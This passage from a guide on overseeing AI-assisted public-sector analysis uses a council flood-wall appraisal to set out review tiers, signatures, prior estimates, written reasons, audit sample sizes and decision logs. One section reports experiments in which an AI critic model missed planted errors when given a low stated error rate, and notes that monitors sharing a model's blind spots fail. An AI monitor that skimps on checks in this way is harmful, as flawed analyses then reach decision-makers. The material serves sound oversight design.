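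The hardest conflict over the signature arises because an organisation can avoid the rules on automated decisions by showing that a human made the decision. This gives it a reason to describe the AI system as only advisory and the reviewer as the decision-maker. If the decision then causes harm, the same description makes the reviewer the obvious person to blame. When an applicant complains about the score, the council could call its grants officer's involvement meaningful even though nobody gave the officer time to read the applications.

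## Setting up review, sign-off and records

The flood appraisal reached the council because a reviewer let five days pass. The office would do better to hold each appraisal until named people have done specific work on it and signed for that work. How much work they should do depends on how much harm a mistake would cause, so the office first has to sort its decisions by that harm.

### Sorting by stakes and reversibility

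The Government Analysis Function's AQuA Book requires somebody to assure every analysis and recommends matching the effort to the risk. Risk depends on how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. Analysts can rarely change the harm (the wall, for example, costs £40m however carefully they work), so assurance mainly makes errors less likely. The AQuA Book calls for more assurance when the method is new, when the decision depends heavily on the analysis, or when it will greatly affect the public. If a high risk remains after further checks and the office still wants to go ahead, the commissioner has to understand that risk fully.

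*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a proposal for controlling AI in software security, treats reversibility as the most important criterion, because an error that someone can undo does only limited harm. A council that clears the wrong drains first can send the crew elsewhere next week, but it can't recover most of the £40m after signing the contract for the wall. Sorting decisions this way is a recommendation that no experiment has tested on appraisals.

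The office should base the level of review on the decision rather than the document, since the same estimate of flood damage could go into a leaflet or support a £40m contract. It should set that level before anyone sees the result, because a welcome answer may otherwise get an easier review.

### An owner who can refuse

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that oversight happens only when an organisation assigns it to particular people. Daria Hvizdalova of the software company Make agrees, saying in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, "If nobody's name is on it, it shouldn't be running." The paper adds that the people assigned need to understand when to intervene and have the power to do it. If they have the responsibility without the power, the organisation has only an illusion of control.

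For the flood appraisal, the owner would normally be the approver. The council can test her authority by asking what would happen if she refused to sign the day before the meeting. If the paper would go to councillors anyway, she doesn't own the decision to release it. The five-day rule should be reversed, so that a lack of response stops the appraisal.

The assurer has to be someone other than the analyst, and should be more independent of the analyst when the stakes are higher. A close colleague may be enough for a small job, while a major one may need someone from another department or an outside reviewer. HM Revenue and Customs has a small team that independently reviews a sample of the department's most important models.

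Experience alone does not protect an assurer from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

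The project plan should include time for the assurer's review. If a proper review takes a day and an assurer receives fifteen appraisals in ten working days, at least five will not be properly reviewed, even if all fifteen are signed off. When there isn't enough time for a proper review, the Government Analysis Function wants the assurance statement to record this and list the known limitations. The approver can then decide whether to postpone the vote.

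### What each signature means

In *Cork v Smith*, two senior lawyers approved the letter, but neither had checked the rule it quoted. Each person who signs should therefore state what they did. The wording below is invented but follows the duties in the AQuA Book.

| Who signs | What they attest |
|---|---|
| Analyst | "I made or adopted every choice in the logs, and I have described the limits of the analysis." |
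| Assurer | "I did not produce this analysis. I checked the items listed here, by the methods listed here, and nothing else." |
| Approver | "I have read and questioned the evidence of those checks. It is good enough for this decision, and someone has dealt with the risks of using AI." |
| Commissioner | "The analysis answers my question. I accept the assumptions and weights marked as mine, and I will use the analysis within its limits." |

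### Judging before looking

An assurer might need half an hour to write down rough figures for the wall's maintenance and damage before opening the appraisal. Doing the same for all eleven assumptions in the log would take much longer.

Several experiments support the idea, but not all do. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research in which making people commit to a judgement first reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. A randomised experiment with trainee teachers found the effect described in the paper's title, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*. But *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three measures designed to interrupt automatic acceptance all failed.

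People who make their own estimate before seeing an AI system's still move towards the AI's estimate. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared pathology experts' first estimates with their final estimates after seeing AI advice. In a statistical model of 560 final estimates, the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI system's had a weight of 0.44. If the same weights applied to an assurer who expected maintenance of £150,000 a year and then saw an AI estimate of £50,000, the assurer's final figure would be about £105,000. The AI's influence appeared to be stronger under time pressure.

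Making a judgement before seeing the AI system's answer may do some harm when the system is usually right. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of diagnosis, clinicians who saw the AI system's opinion first scored 85%, and those who judged first and used it as a second opinion scored 82%. The overall difference was not statistically significant, but clinicians who saw the AI system's opinion first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI system alone scored 87%, so clinicians had good reason to follow it. Nobody has measured how often the flood system is right, so it is worth taking half an hour to make an independent estimate.

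### Ranges and written reasons

Asking for a range instead of a single figure makes the analyst find out how uncertain the figure is, which may mean calling an engineer or running the model again. The evidence for this measure is indirect. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites a study in which people were less likely to rely on wrong AI answers that began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", although the effect depended on the phrasing. None of this research tested numerical ranges in appraisals, so using them remains a recommendation.

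There is stronger evidence for written reasons. In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), students on a US data science course wrote a short research proposal and then received eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four suggestions were deliberately flawed. One, for example, recommended a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references. The main comparison, with 129 students, was between those who only had to accept or reject each suggestion and those who also had to explain each choice.

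Students who had to give reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for those who did not. They accepted 86% of the sound suggestions, compared with 81%, so they had not simply become more suspicious. Requiring reasons for agreement matters because a form that asks for reasons only when someone disagrees makes it easier to agree.

Many of the students' reasons were superficial, and they still accepted two in five of the flawed suggestions. The measure also reduces goodwill. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes earlier findings that the measures that best reduced over-reliance were often the ones people found most frustrating. An office can limit the burden by asking for reasons only on assumptions that could reverse the advice. Reviewers would then need to write something like "I compared it with the accounts for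 two similar walls" rather than just "Agreed".

### A second system as critic

A second AI system can check an appraisal in minutes, but its agreement is weak evidence if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) makes this point about its own experiment, in which every version of the AI system came from one model family. An office can measure the problem by comparing how often the second system misses errors planted by people with how often it misses the first system's own errors. Suppose the first system makes a serious error in 5% of appraisals, and the second misses 20% of planted errors. If their mistakes were unrelated, 1% of appraisals would contain a serious error that the second system missed. If it misses 60% of the first system's own errors, the figure rises to 3%.

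The critic's instructions also affect how many errors it catches. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a planted wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the critic let no errors through. When the prompt gave a rate of 3%, the critic usually looked up nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Adding a warning that the stated rate was unverified did not help. In this experiment, every missed error was in a line the critic had not looked up, so an office should instruct its critic to check every figure instead of letting it decide how much to check.

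Lijo also compared a cheaper model paired with a critic against the stronger model alone. The pair cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long, and the critic found nothing to correct because the drafts contained no errors. This is one researcher's preprint, and it tested only one critic model, so other systems may behave differently.

A human second reader has a similar limit. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* notes that a reader brought in to settle disagreements can correct an AI error only if the human readers did not make the same error. But people may challenge a machine more readily than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the odds of a second radiologist overturning a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when that opinion came from AI.

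### Auditing approved analyses

An audit takes a random sample of analyses that have already passed review and checks them again thoroughly. Suppose 2% of an office's approved analyses contain a serious error. If the auditor recognises every error, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − error rate)^sample size

For a sample of 60, this is 1 − 0.98^60, or 70%. To raise the chance to 95%, the sample must be large enough that 0.98^*n* is no more than 0.05:

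*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98 = 148.3

The office therefore needs 149 analyses. At £900 for each check, that would cost about £134,000.

Auditors miss some errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes an American case in which invented citations got past both the lawyer who filed them and the trial court, whose order relied on them. An auditor who recognises only 60% of errors has a 52% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 60, and would need a sample of 249 for a 95% chance.

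The formula also assumes that the sample is a small fraction of the analyses. An office that approves only 100 analyses a year, two of them wrong, would need to audit 78 to have a 95% chance of finding an error. A small council may do better to check every important appraisal properly.

Even after 60 clean audits, the true error rate could still be as high as 4.9%, at 95% confidence. Lijo gives a rule of thumb for how many clean audits in a row would show that errors are rare enough to stop checking, which is 3 divided by the highest acceptable error rate. In the earlier £900 example, checking stopped being worthwhile below an error rate of 0.75%, so the office would need about 400 clean audits in a row to show that its error rate was that low.

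Errors may also cluster in one team or one type of work, so an office should sample each team and type of appraisal separately. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) gives the example of Indian voting machines, where officials check the paper records of five machines in each area. If someone had tampered with 5% of the machines in an area, officials would miss it about 77% of the time. The checks are good at detecting tampering across the whole country, but poor at detecting it in a few places.

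*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends recording what kind of human review each audited case had, how much AI helped with that review, and when any defect was found. These records would show whether reviewers are catching errors or leaving them for auditors. The sampling arithmetic is sound, but the studies here don't test whether audits make reviewers more careful. An audit also comes too late for a decision that can't be undone, so it can't replace a full review of the wall.

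### Why the override rate is not enough

Many organisations track how often reviewers overrule the AI system. Hvizdalova told ITPro that a 99% approval rate probably means reviewers are rubber-stamping its output, and Janet Bastiman of Napier AI called an override rate near zero "a red flag".

A high approval rate is a reason to look more closely, but it can't show by itself whether the reviewer is catching errors. If the system makes a serious error in 1% of analyses, a perfect reviewer will approve 99%. If it makes one in 5%, a reviewer who approves 99% is catching at most a fifth of the errors.

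A higher override rate doesn't prove that review is working either. Suppose 50 of 1,000 analyses are wrong. One reviewer sends back 50, including 45 that are wrong. Another sends back 50 at random, including two or three that are wrong. Both have an override rate of 5%, but the second reviewer has let almost every error through and delayed nearly 50 sound analyses. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends reading individual cases and checking how long reviews took, as well as counting corrections.

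An office can also plant errors in an analysis and count how many its reviewers catch, provided someone removes the rest before the analysis is released. The UK's energy department uses a deliberately sabotaged model to train people in quality assurance. Planted errors may also help keep reviewers alert. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites research in which experts became less watchful when a machine was reliably right and more watchful again when its reliability varied.

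The reviewer's first estimate is also useful. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) explains that if people choose before they see a recommendation, researchers can tell whether they agreed independently or changed their minds. If an assurer's first estimates always match the AI system's figures exactly, somebody should ask whether the assurer wrote them after seeing those figures.

### What the record contains

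The decisions log, which the AQuA Book keeps separate from the assumptions log, records what people decided, when and why, who made each decision and who signed it off. For machine-generated work, the file also needs:

- every prompt, including follow-up messages
- the name and version of the AI model, and the date of each run
- the data, code and spreadsheet, in the versions the analyst used
- the specifications that the analyst or the system tried and rejected, with their results
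- the name of the person who accepted each important assumption

Darapaneni and colleagues would add whether the person who adopted a recommendation could have overridden it, and whether anyone can reverse the resulting action. Best Practice and Impact's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a draft guide for government analysts, says that good logs also help analysts push back against unrealistic demands.

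The AQuA Book adds provisions for black-box models at each stage of a project. At the start, the commissioner and analyst should discuss whether such a model suits the problem, what ethical issues it raises, and whether the organisation has the skills to use it. During design, the analyst should record why they chose the approach and consider automatic checks for unexpected behaviour. Before release, the approver signs off on the risks and ethics, which may involve an ethics committee and plans for regular review.

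Much of this guidance assumes a model that repeatedly makes the same kind of prediction. The flood appraisal is instead a one-off spreadsheet that anyone can read, produced by an AI system whose workings are opaque. The assurer can check the formulas directly, but needs an engineer to judge the figures the system put into them.

The entry below shows how the flood team might record one decision. The names, dates and new figures are invented.

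| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Enter £120,000 a year for the wall's maintenance (range £90,000 to £160,000) |
| Made by | Priya Shah, analyst, 3 December 2026 |
| Reason | The AI system left the cell blank, and the spreadsheet counted it as zero. Tom Reed, engineer, based the new figure on the accounts for three similar walls. |
| AI system | Appraisal assistant, version 4.2, run on 16 November 2026 |
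| Prompt | Saved in full. It asked for the option with the highest net present value and did not mention maintenance. |
| Data | Engineers' cost estimates of 9 November; discount rate of 3%, checked against the Green Book |
| Tried and rejected | No maintenance (wall worth £15.4m): no evidence for it. 1% of the building cost, or £400,000 a year (wall worth £4.3m): a rule of thumb, less reliable than real accounts. **This version would reverse the advice.** |
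| Effect | The wall is worth £12.0m and the scheme £9.9m |
| Assurer | Grace Obi. Wrote down £80,000 to £180,000 on 7 December, before opening the file. Agrees, having checked two of the three sets of accounts. |
| Accepted by | Helen Marsh, approver, 10 December 2026 |
| Still open | No source for the £2.0m of damage avoided. The scheme is now better if the true figure is below £1.92m. |
| Reopen if | A new estimate of maintenance exceeds £197,000, or by 10 June 2027 |

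The rejected specifications are the most useful part for the approver because they show that one plausible method would have favoured the scheme. She can then ask Reed whether his three walls are similar to this one. She should not sign off the whole appraisal while the damage figure has no source.

### Paperwork and lost savings

One objection to such procedures is that people will fill in the forms without thinking. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls the result "fictional human oversight", in which the organisation appears to be in control but no longer is. Tao and colleagues did find superficial reasons, so the risk is real, though their students still made better choices. An office can test its procedure by planting errors for reviewers to find. If reviewers catch no more of them with the form than without it, the office should drop the form. It should also drop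 any field that no approver, auditor or later analyst uses.

The other objection, that review takes back the time AI saved, is partly true. When OpenAI announced GDPval, its test of AI on professional tasks, it claimed that leading models were roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo points out that an expert needed 404 minutes to do a typical task and 109 minutes to review an AI draft. With review included, even an instant draft can't make the work more than 3.7 times faster. For GPT-5, a model from 2025, the speedup ranged from 1.1 times, if the expert redid every unsatisfactory draft from scratch, to 3.6 times.

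But time saved by not checking isn't necessarily a saving. Lijo suggests calculating how expensive an error has to be before it cancels out the benefit:

break-even cost of an error = time saved per task ÷ extra errors per task

If AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, the office saves time overall only if correcting an error takes less than ten hours on average (18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes).

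Suppose the full procedure for the flood appraisal costs £4,000 in staff time and catches 60% of errors like the missing maintenance, each of which could leave the council £2.9m worse off. The procedure is worthwhile if at least one appraisal in about 435 contains such an error. The objection is right for a decision where a mistake would cost £2,000, because the procedure would cost more than the mistake.

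### Full and light procedures

The full procedure suits decisions that are expensive or impossible to undo, such as building the wall, demolishing a bridge or changing a rule that affects thousands of people. It should also apply when a mistake would seriously harm someone even if the sum is small, as with a refused grant for flood doors. It includes an independent estimate, a range and a written reason for each assumption that could reverse the advice, an outside expert, the complete record and all four signatures.

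A light procedure is enough for deciding which drains to clear first this month, or for rerunning an approved spreadsheet with new rainfall data. It still needs a named owner and a separate assurer, who might spend twenty minutes checking the inputs most likely to change the answer. For a repeat run, the Government Analysis Function suggests concentrating on the data, the settings and whether everyone is using the right version. The log entry can be three lines long, and the analysis becomes eligible for random audits.

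The assurer should be able to move a case from the light procedure to the full one, for example after finding a figure with no source that could reverse the advice. Moving a case from full to light should require the owner's signature and a reason. In an emergency, such as a river that will flood tonight, the council may have to act on a quick check. It can hire temporary barriers, but should postpone the permanent wall until after the full review.
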